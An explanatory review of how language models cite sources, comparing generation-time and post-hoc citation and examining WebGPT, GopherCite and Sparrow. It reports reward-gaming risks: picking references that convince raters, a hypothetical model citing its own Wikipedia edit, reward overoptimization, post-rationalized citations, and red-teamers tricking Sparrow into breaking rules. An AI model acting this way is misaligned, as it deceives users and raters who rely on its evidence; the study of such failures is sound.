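*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite as they write with models that write an answer and then add citations. The comparison used four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (claims to verify). Nearly all the methods used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model.

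The table leaves out specially fine-tuned models and methods without retrieval. "Plain retrieval" gives the model search results and little else. "Advanced" compares Chain-of-Thought Citation, in which the model reasons in steps as it cites, with Citation-Enhanced Generation, which repeatedly searches for evidence and checks it against the draft. Correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

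| Dataset | Method | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Plain retrieval | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| | Advanced | 20.5% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 74.8% |
| LongBench-Cite | Plain retrieval | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| | Advanced | 12.1% | 11.5% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
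| REASONS | Plain retrieval | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| | Advanced | 27.2% | 25.9% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| FEVER | Plain retrieval | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |
| | Advanced | 93.7% | 76.6% | 27.2% | 74.4% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, because this covers more of the right sources. They recommend citing while writing when precision matters most, as in strict verification of single claims. Two library experts checked 100 answers for each method on each dataset. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Citation hallucination rates were 37% and 41%, respectively. These rates include real sources outside the reference collection as well as invented ones, but a 37% rate is still poor support for recommending the method in medicine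 or law.

The recommendation is also stronger than the evidence. The advanced methods differ in much more than when they cite. The plain retrieval methods are a fairer comparison. Among them, citing while writing was more correct on three of the four datasets and faster on three. Citing afterwards had better coverage on all four, but coverage is hard to interpret. The researchers define it as the share of reference citations that appear in the response, which sounds the same as recall, yet for Citation-Enhanced Generation on ALCE, coverage is 74.8% and recall is 31.8%.

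One result on ALCE looks like an error. The model that cited afterwards without retrieval had perfect precision and 88.1% correctness, but its correctness fell to 34.0% when it was given search results. The researchers don't explain this result, which contradicts their conclusion that retrieval improves citations for both approaches on every dataset.

The study compares systems by when they cite, not when they search. Both plain retrieval methods fetch their sources before prompting the model. GopherCite also reads pages first, then writes its answer, then adds its quotation. RARR searches only after the whole text is written. So these results don't refute the 2022 comparison by Bohnet and colleagues, in which searching first produced more attributable answers. Saxena and colleagues also didn't measure conversational quality. Schreieder and colleagues found that most research on adding sources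 afterwards is about question answering, so there is little other evidence for dialogue.

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue for citing sources while writing the answer. They say that adding citations to a finished answer can trace sources in fine detail but requires a second pass. In their model, the marker for each document carries an average of the numerical representations of the document's words, rather than being an arbitrary number. A small classifier decides when to cite, and the model picks the document whose representation best matches what it is writing. Citation quality rose by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over Front, an earlier model that also cites as it writes. These gains show that citing while writing can be improved, but not that it works better than adding citations afterwards.

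### A source that did not produce the answer

The main objection to adding sources afterwards concerns citation faithfulness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* defines a faithful citation as one that points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and causally affected it. A page found after the model has answered can't have affected the answer, so the paper calls citations added afterwards unfaithful by design.

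That claim is too sweeping for RARR and WikiChat. When RARR changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours", the new figure comes from the article it cites. Only the sentences RARR leaves unchanged get a source that played no part in writing them. WikiChat's checked claims come from memory, but each one stays in the reply only if a passage supports it, so a different passage could have removed it. The paper suggests a similar test of faithfulness, in which the model should change its statement, or how it arrives at it, when the relevant information in the document changes.

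Models that search first can also be unfaithful. The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different passage and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage.

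*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test in 2026 with a much smaller model and found lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of the claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models, and the first counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, so it isn't clear why the rates are so far apart.

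The newer study also ran the model on the same passages without the added words, as a control. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. With the words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, so that high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citations. The first study reported 55% for passages of this type and had no such control.

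Even the lower rates are open to interpretation. A model told to answer from the passages may cite the cartoon summary because it contains the words, and the researchers didn't check by hand how often this explains the change. They argue that a reader who opened the summary would find the wording and be reassured. But the added phrase breaks off before it names the role, so a careful reader should reject the citation. The citations that the test detects in cases like this are wrong as well as unfaithful, so an ordinary check for support would also catch them.

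### What the reader needs

The best reply to the objection is that a reader checking a claim needs evidence for it and doesn't need to know how the model produced it. If someone wants to know whether Britain issued the Penny Black in 1840, a museum page with the date is good evidence whether the model read it before or after answering. People often write from memory and look up a reference later, and the reference is still useful. Under AIS, too, a claim counts as attributed if the source supports it, regardless of when the model found the source.

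The reply works when the page is reliable and the claim is simple. It works less well when the system has gone looking for agreement, because a determined search can find support for many false claims. RARR counts a claim as attributed if any source supports it, even if others contradict it. How much an agreeing page should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often the search would also find one for a false claim:

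$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{page})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{page})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{page} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{page} \mid \text{false})}$$

The way a system finds its sources affects how strongly they support a claim, even if the reader doesn't care what the model was thinking. An example with invented numbers shows why RARR's neutral questions matter. Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true, and a neutral search finds an agreeing page for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A claim with an agreeing page then has about an 88% chance of being true. If the system instead searches using the claim's own wording, and finds agreement for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, that chance is only about 79%, although the reader sees the same page and link.

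Some tasks also require the answer to come from the document. If a lawyer asks what a contract allows, the model should answer from the contract and not from its memory of similar ones. A clause that seems to support the answer may be subject to an exception 20 pages later, which a quick search for support would miss. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* makes this argument for law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking a citation takes expertise. The argument is hard to reconcile with the advice of Saxena and colleagues to add citations afterwards when the stakes are high. Their advice is reasonable for finding evidence for separate factual claims, but interpreting a document requires reading it first.

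Reading sources first also makes sense for recent events and obscure subjects, where a draft from memory is likely to be wrong or uninformative. RARR can correct a sentence but has no step for adding what the draft left out, which is why WikiChat runs a separate search. Adding sources afterwards works better for familiar topics, text whose style is worth keeping, and models that a developer can't retrain. In a chatbot, it also leaves greetings and jokes unchanged, if the system can tell which sentences need a source.

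## WebGPT and GopherCite: question answering trained to show evidence

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) are research prototypes that read web pages before answering a question, then show passages from those pages as evidence. Both learned from people who compared pairs of answers along with the evidence for each. The models behind them are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In both projects, picking the best of many answers improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. Both teams found that an answer can include a genuine quotation and still be false.

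### A browser made of text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a summary containing the question, part of the current page and a list of its past actions, then writes one command.

| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
| Search | The browser sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
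| Click on a link | A new page opens |
| Find in page | The browser jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Scroll, top, back | The model moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | The browser saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| End and answer | Browsing stops and the model writes its answer |
| End as nonsense or controversial | Browsing stops and there is no answer |

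WebGPT can create a reference only with its quote command. The browser checks that the passage is on the page, then saves it with the page's title and domain name, so the model can't save a reference to a page that doesn't exist. When browsing ends, the model gets a new prompt with only the question and the saved passages, and writes an answer with numbered citations.

In one randomly chosen example, the question is why people decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT saved five passages, three of them from the same page on a Vermont radio station's website. Its answer explains that each word has a different history and cites a passage containing that claim. The answer cites only two of the five saved passages.

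### References for the raters

To teach GPT-3 the commands, OpenAI paid people to answer questions with the same browser. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and the model learned to imitate them. People then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, each taking about ten minutes. The demonstrations and comparisons took more than 5,000 hours in total, and five people supplied about half of the data. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), the Reddit forum for simple explanations.

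The references were mainly for the people making these comparisons. OpenAI required the model to cite sources because its claims could be technical, subjective or vague, and it's easier to check whether a reliable source supports a claim than to find out whether the claim is true. The raters did no research of their own. They counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference supported it.

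In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy each source was, marked how well it supported each claim, compared the answers on several criteria and then gave an overall verdict. They were told to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer addressed the question, and only later coherence. But for most of the project, they had to complete the detailed steps in just one task out of ten.

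Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall verdicts, which didn't specify whether an answer had lost because of a bad source or a clumsy sentence. They also tried training it to predict some of the detailed marks, but this didn't make it noticeably more accurate. The verdicts were also noisy, since two raters agreed only 73% of the time, with a tie against a clear preference counted as half an agreement.

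### Better than the demonstrators and Reddit

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only imitates the demonstrators shouldn't be expected to score above 50%, so Nakano and colleagues attribute the difference to human feedback.

They also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and references for this test, and raters judged the text alone. They also hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. The result suggests that a model trained to collect evidence can still write explanations that people like.

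The top Reddit answers were sometimes weak, though. The highest-voted answer to the question about "bad" words just recommends a podcast. People also use the forum to get original, simplified explanations, and the researchers didn't want raters to judge answers on those qualities. They consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, because both sets of answers had references and the raters had detailed criteria.

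Neither comparison shows how much the references reduce answer quality. Measuring this would take a second WebGPT, trained in the same way but not required to quote.

### Sixty-four attempts at every question

The researchers tried two ways of using the reward model to improve the model that imitated the demonstrators. One was reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. The other was to have the original model answer each question 64 times and keep the answer the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the original model's single answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the best WebGPT model used no reinforcement learning.

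Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score what it found once the searches are finished. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation and reranking, which may have made its mistakes easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, so reranking them afterwards offers less variety to choose from.

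The size of the gain is easier to appreciate as an amount of training data. By the preference formula given earlier, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead in reward of

$$\ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.75$$

Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward by about 0.13. If that trend continued, matching the gain from reranking would take almost six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations. But reranking needs 64 browsing sessions for every question, each with up to 100 actions. That's acceptable in an experiment but slow and expensive for a chat system.

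Gao, Schulman and Hilton, two of whom had helped develop WebGPT, studied how far a reward model's score can be raised before it stops being a good measure of answer quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they optimized answers against one reward model and graded them with another, which they treated as the true standard. The second model's score followed a different curve for reinforcement learning than for reranking, so an amount of optimization that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

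### Convincing sources and unearned trust

A rater who checks only the references a model provides can't see what it left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They expect this to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and OpenAI concludes that citations will eventually be insufficient for judging accuracy. Nakano and colleagues propose debate as a remedy, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim, but they didn't test it.

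The WebGPT paper reports what appeared to be early signs of cherry-picking, because the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question. The paper tested this by asking about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in three ways, such as "Could Walt Disney really be reanimated?", "Where is Walt Disney's body?" and "When will Walt Disney be reanimated?" Questions that assumed the false belief tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was small and the wording had no clear effect. All three sizes of WebGPT rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. The paper didn't examine whether the references were one-sided, so there is little evidence that WebGPT cherry-picked, even though the incentive to do so is clear.

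The paper also describes a cruder possible trick, in which a model that can fill in web forms edits Wikipedia and cites its own edit. If a model stumbled on this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

References can help careful raters find mistakes, but they can also make hurried readers too trusting. OpenAI says that cited answers often have "an air of authority" that hides basic errors. Later experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral gave this worry some support.

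### GopherCite answers first and quotes second

In their announcement of GopherCite, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) write that "raw" language models such as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher didn't meet DeepMind's standards for safe deployment. GopherCite is a version of Gopher that backs each answer with a quotation. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged and reads long extracts from up to ten of the resulting pages, rather than browsing.

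The output is a single string containing a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. Special markers separate the parts so that software can display them in different boxes. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane".

Language models write from left to right, so the order of the parts matters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes the probability of the output as

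$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text from the search. GopherCite settles on an answer and then picks a quotation that fits it. This is convenient for developers, who can score the answer separately, or supply a claim of their own and have the model find evidence for it.

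WebGPT, by contrast, saves its quotations before it writes the answer. GopherCite has also read the page by the time it answers, so the page may have shaped the answer. But the model may instead have answered from memory and then found a sentence that agrees, which is the post-rationalization discussed in the last section. The DeepMind researchers say they do not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects the model's reason for its answer.

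### What a word-for-word quotation guarantees

While GopherCite is writing a quotation, the software blocks every token that wouldn't continue a passage from one of the retrieved pages. For example, if the only matching passage is "their talking Great Dane", the model can't write "Pyrenees" after "Great". The model writes its claim without this restriction. Even without the block, the model quoted word for word about 75% of the time after a short round of fine-tuning.

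The block was a prototype with some gaps, so the researchers also penalized faulty outputs during reinforcement learning. An output lost two points if, for instance, it gave the wrong title, left out the claim or misquoted the source.

A quotation lets the user judge the evidence at once, unlike LaMDA's links. When asked who died doing the luge at the Olympics, a version of Gopher prompted to chat invented a South Korean athlete at the 2018 games. GopherCite named Nodar Kumaritashvili and quoted a news report of his death at the 2010 games.

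GopherCite guarantees only that a quotation's wording matches the source. The model can start a new fragment in the middle of a quotation, and some of the examples DeepMind wrote for it join two fragments with an ellipsis, which can change the meaning. The raters and the reward model were given the title and the quotation, but not the web address or the rest of the page. If the next paragraph on the page contradicted the quotation, nothing in the training would have penalized the model for leaving it out.

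GopherCite can quote a source accurately and still give an answer that is unsupported or doesn't address the question. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team, it answered "Castleford", but its quotation mentioned only the rugby team, so raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this, but the reply didn't explain why, so raters marked it as supported but not plausible. DeepMind's main score counts only answers that are both plausible and supported.

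### How DeepMind trained it

OpenAI had paid people to write demonstrations for WebGPT. For GopherCite, DeepMind instead gave Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with evidence. Raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of them.

They then trained a much smaller reward model on 33,242 comparisons. It learned to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was supported and plausible, with the two tasks weighted equally.

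The researchers built 5,817 of the comparisons from a fact-checking dataset. Some of these pair an answer backed by real evidence with the same answer backed by random sentences, and label the one with real evidence as better. This trains the reward model directly to score irrelevant evidence lower, which votes like those in *Search Arena* would hardly do.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers weighted the reward at 0.9 and the drift penalty at 0.1. Without the penalty, the model could end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

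For reranking, the model wrote up to 64 answers, each after reading one of the pages.

### How often the evidence held up

The researchers tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and on 121 from ELI5. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible. "Supervised" means fine-tuned without reinforcement learning.

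| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |
| Human answer with a Wikipedia passage | 83.5 | |

Reranking clearly helped, raising the supervised model's score by 30 points on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5. Reinforcement learning without reranking gave a gain of about ten points on each set, which exceeds its 95% margin of error only when the two sets are combined.

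It is unclear from the table whether reinforcement learning still helps when the system also reranks. With reinforcement learning, the system gave six fewer good answers out of 115 on Natural Questions and eleven more out of 121 on ELI5. The margins of error, calculated as for LaMDA, are about 11 and 12 percentage points, larger than either difference. The researchers think the loss on Natural Questions may be real, because reinforcement learning made the answers less varied and used four times as many ELI5 questions. The gain on ELI5 is more believable because reinforcement learning was ahead for every number of drafts they tried. However, they reported the best of 16 because it had done best, apparently on the same questions, so 66.9% may be slightly too high.

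Selecting more strongly for reward may also have produced replies that suited the question less well. Raters counted an answer as plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in conversation. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers fell as the reward model selected from more of the reinforcement-learning model's answers.

Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to popular Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. WebGPT's figure was 69%, but the tests were very different. DeepMind used only Reddit answers that linked to a source and weren't unusually short or long, and these are probably better than average. It also left the quotations in GopherCite's answers. Raters often based their choice on how an answer was structured, and GopherCite's claims tended to be shorter. The test had so few questions that a tie falls just inside the researchers' 90% confidence interval.

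### Saying "I don't know"

GopherCite can also use the reward model's scores to determine when not to answer. If even the best draft scores below a chosen threshold, the system outputs "I don't know". A developer can raise the threshold for medical questions, for example, and lower it for trivia without retraining the model. The reward score was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

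When GopherCite answered only about 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. For every 100 questions, this works out roughly as follows.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70 attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
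| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70 attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, the system withholds 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm of a bad answer is at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. The trade-off is much better on ELI5, where the system withholds 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, so refusing makes more sense when the questions are hard.

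The 90% is higher than the 83.5% for people, but the human answers covered every question, and people could presumably also improve their score by skipping questions they were unsure about. The researchers leave that comparison to future work. They also didn't ask users how they felt about a system that declines three questions in ten.

WebGPT has no such threshold. In some of its demonstrations, people avoid answering the question, so the model could learn to do the same, but the developer can't control how often it does.

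### Supported but false

TruthfulQA is a test of questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* reports two ratings of the same GopherCite answers to these questions. One group of raters saw the answers with their evidence and judged 59.3% of them supported and plausible. Another group saw the answers without the evidence, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful.

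Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, that leaves

$$59.3\% - 22.4\% = 36.9\%$$

of the answers that were supported and plausible but not truthful. So at least six in ten of the answers that passed DeepMind's main test failed the test of truth.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true, but the instructions and training examples hadn't prepared them for slogans and fiction. They rejected, however, an answer that the lines on your palm mean "you are a heartless pig", which came from a joke article.

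The researchers also blame the format, which requires GopherCite to quote a source. It's hard to find a page that says, for example, that Red Bull doesn't give you wings. GopherCite did well when someone had written an article to correct the misconception, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Some true statements can't be supported by any short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, the system would need to list the occupations of all of them.

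GopherCite was also less truthful than Gopher, which scored 31.0% without any sources. Gopher avoided some false claims by giving uninformative answers, whereas GopherCite nearly always tried to answer. Quoting sources made GopherCite's answers easier to check, but the share that were both truthful and informative was almost the same, at 22.2% compared with 21.2% for Gopher.

WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Nakano and colleagues report that 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it said you might cut yourself. The two systems had different raters and underlying models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI's raters judged how trustworthy the sources were and accepted common knowledge without a reference, and both rules probably make it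 easier to give a sensible answer to a silly question.

WebGPT still quoted some very unreliable pages. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Here too, an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. A threshold on the reward can't filter out such answers if the reward model scores them highly.

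In a more ordinary example, from Natural Questions, GopherCite was asked where wild sockeye salmon come from. It answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska", copied from a page that promotes the seller's own salmon. Raters marked the answer as supported and plausible. The answer is roughly right, but it repeats an advertisement as neutral fact. Restricting the system to approved sources wouldn't fully solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list of approved sites could cover every question.

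### One question at a time

Both systems answer single questions. DeepMind's raters saw each claim in a box that looked like a chat message, but with no earlier messages. The tests therefore don't show whether either system can follow a conversation, work out who "he" refers to, or stay consistent with what it said earlier.

They don't cover small talk either. GopherCite has to back every answer with a quotation, and WebGPT can't answer until it has saved at least one reference, so neither is suited to replying to a greeting. The style of the answers also suggests that showing evidence makes a model less conversational, though nobody measured this. When asked when the ship *Hector* arrived in Pictou, in Canada, the chatty version of Gopher wrongly called it the first sailing ship to reach Nova Scotia and added, "It carried more than a hundred people!" GopherCite replied "15 September 1773"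 and gave a quotation. Its answer is more precise and much easier to check, but it does little to keep a conversation going.

Neither project had a separate safety objective. Each reward model produced a single score for how much people would like an answer, so a well-sourced answer to a dangerous question would score lower only if raters objected to it. WebGPT could stop browsing if a question seemed controversial, but the researchers didn't report how reliably it did so. DeepMind designed GopherCite's task to fit into open-ended dialogue, and its next system, Sparrow, added conversation and safety rules.

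## Sparrow: citing sources in dialogue while following safety rules

Sparrow is a chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022 to show evidence for factual replies and follow a list of safety rules. Like GopherCite, it learned from human preferences through reinforcement learning. Unlike GopherCite, it can also reply without a source, and a second reward model checks its replies for broken rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that people preferred Sparrow to simpler versions and that it was harder to trick into breaking the rules. It also reports that these goals can conflict, because replies that people like sometimes break rules, and a search can find convincing evidence for a reply that Sparrow shouldn't give.

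### Two replies with evidence and two without

Sparrow started as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, prompted to act as a helpful assistant. When it uses evidence, it writes a search query, gets a short extract from a web page through Google, and reads the extract along with the whole conversation before replying. The user sees the extract with the reply.

To train Sparrow, DeepMind showed people a conversation with four possible next replies, two with evidence and two without, and asked which was best. A preference model then learned to predict their choices. If people tend to choose a sourced reply to a question about the International Space Station and a plain reply to "Hi", the model learns to score evidence highly only in the first case. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) credits this mixture of replies with teaching the model when an answer needs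 evidence. The researchers didn't have to write a definition of a factual claim like the one Google wrote for LaMDA's crowdworkers.

DeepMind's announcement includes an example conversation. Sparrow quotes search results when it answers a question about the space station and a follow-up question. The user then asks whether Sparrow would go to space, and it replies, without citing a source, that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere.

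### A separate model for the rules

DeepMind's rules forbid threats, insults, stereotypes, medical and financial advice, and pretending to be human, among other things. To collect examples of broken rules, the researchers asked people to trick the chatbot into breaking a specific rule, and other people then rated the conversations. The rule model learned from these ratings to estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken a rule, given the conversation and the rule's text.

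The researchers tested whether specific rules worked better than a single rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations with the chatbot as it was before training. In about half, people tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest they looked for any kind of harm. People were more likely to get the chatbot to break a rule when they targeted that rule, especially if it was one that doesn't readily come to mind, such as the rule against financial advice. Raters also agreed more about specific rules, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

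The rule model was also more accurate than a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it would rank them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the classifier. With half the training data, it reached 81%. Needing less data is useful because people have to produce it by provoking a chatbot into saying unpleasant things.

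However, a list of rules can't cover every harm. When people looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of their conversations contained problems that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. The general rule is therefore still useful for identifying which specific rules are missing.

### How the system picks a reply

The main version of Sparrow writes eight replies for each turn, half with evidence and half without, and shows the user the one with the highest score. The score of a reply $s$ is

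$$R(s) = \frac{e^{p(s)}}{e^{p(s)} + e^{\bar{p}}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(s)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p(s)$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{p}$ is an average preference score, and $r_i(s)$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first part is the usual preference formula, so it gives the chance that people would prefer this reply to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the scores for all $n$ rules.

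Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take, and one rule forbids medical advice. One reply gives a dose and quotes a health website, while another suggests asking a pharmacist and cites no source.

| | Preference compared with average | Medical-advice rule | Other rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with a source | 1 point above | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.73 × 0.44 | 0.32 |
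| Referral without a source | Average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 × 0.98 | 0.49 |

People would prefer the sourced reply to an average one 73% of the time, but its low score on the medical-advice rule reduces its overall score, so the system picks the referral.

The outcome depends on the number of rules, though. If every additional rule also gets a score of 0.98, the referral stays at 0.49 while the sourced reply rises to 0.48 with four rules, 0.52 with five and 0.61 with ten. With five or more rules, the system would therefore pick the sourced reply, even though it is just as likely to break the medical rule as before. With ten rules, the rule model's estimated probability of a violation would have to be almost 98% before the system chose the referral. DeepMind's list has more than five rules, so its formula penalizes a single clear violation much less than the two-rule example suggests.

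An alternative would be to use only the lowest rule score. The sourced reply would then get 0.73 × 0.20, or about 0.15, regardless of the number of rules. The researchers did consider only the most likely violation when they tested how well the rule model could tell whether a chatbot had broken any rule. Using the mean keeps one false alarm from ruining a good reply's score, and false alarms become more common as the list of rules grows. Google dealt with the same problem in LaMDA by discarding drafts below a safety threshold before ranking the rest.

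For reinforcement learning, DeepMind added the preference and rule scores, along with terms that favor short and correctly formatted replies. Because the scores are added, a reply that people like enough can earn a good reward despite breaking a rule. How often this happens depends on the relative size of the scores and on whether people tend to like replies that break rules.

### When Sparrow shows a source

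People who asked Sparrow factual questions judged its answers plausible and supported by its evidence 78% of the time. Raters also judged whether each reply needed a source, and Sparrow's decision whether to cite evidence matched their judgement about 90% of the time. That is a good result for a system trained only on preferences between replies.

In 7% of cases, raters thought a reply needed a source and Sparrow didn't provide one. About half the time, they changed their minds after reading the reply, so only three or four cases in a hundred were omissions that raters still objected to. The researchers found three common reasons for these:

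- Sparrow had correctly declined to answer, for example because the question was medical.
- The search results were all poor, so a reply without evidence scored higher.
- The rater had made a mistake.

A refusal without a citation isn't really a failure, since it has nothing to cite. Other replies without a citation are more of a problem, because a user can't tell whether no source was needed or the system couldn't find a good one.

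Later research suggests that models don't learn human judgements about when to cite from web text alone. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared the sentences that people and language models select as needing a citation. All but one of the models selected sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" substantially more often than people did, in two cases by over 25%. The paper attributes this to how common the label is in training text. Direct comparisons like DeepMind's could correct this tendency, provided the raters represent the system's users.

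Sparrow did about as well as GopherCite on difficult questions. The researchers made Sparrow always search and tested both systems on the 121 ELI5 questions from GopherCite's evaluation. Raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's to be supported and plausible, a difference within the margin of error. They preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. In its own paper, GopherCite scored 66.9% on the same questions with the same number of drafts, so scores on a test this small can easily vary by several points. Sparrow is also smaller and faster than GopherCite and can handle follow-up questions, apparently without giving worse answers.

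Sparrow's use of evidence is fairly crude. It reads only one extract at a time, so it can't combine two pages to answer a question such as whether two film directors come from the same country. GopherCite chose its quotation from a longer text, but DeepMind dropped that feature from Sparrow to make room for the conversation in the prompt. Sparrow often copies its evidence word for word, which makes a reply easy to check but less like conversation. The researchers suggest more rules to discourage this. They didn't investigate whether the sources were trustworthy.

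### Correctness and trust

A reply can be supported by its cited evidence and still be wrong, so the researchers ran a small study of correctness. Participants held 200 conversations made up of factual questions and follow-ups, half with Sparrow and half with the original chatbot, which didn't search. Some of the researchers then checked the factual claims in each reply against outside sources, ignoring any evidence Sparrow had shown. The participants also rated how trustworthy the chatbot was.

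| | Original chatbot, no search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies rated true | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations rated trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Conversations rated very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

Sparrow reduced the share of replies that were false or mostly false from 37% to 18%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers graded their own system and could tell which replies came from it whenever evidence appeared. They also left out replies they were unsure about. The users weren't trying to get wrong answers from Sparrow, and the researchers say that wrong answers aren't hard to find if you try.

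Trust rose by about as much as accuracy, as it should. But this doesn't show that people trusted Sparrow because it was more accurate. In Li and Aral's experiment, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, so Sparrow's users may have trusted it more simply because it showed evidence. Sparrow's researchers made both chatbots take at least six seconds to reply, to reduce the effect of speed on the ratings. They could have tested the effect of the evidence by hiding it from some users.

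### Replies people like can break rules

When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind says the original chatbot broke rules about three times as often. The 8% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, in which most people aren't trying to cause trouble, and a more skilled or persistent attacker might succeed more often.

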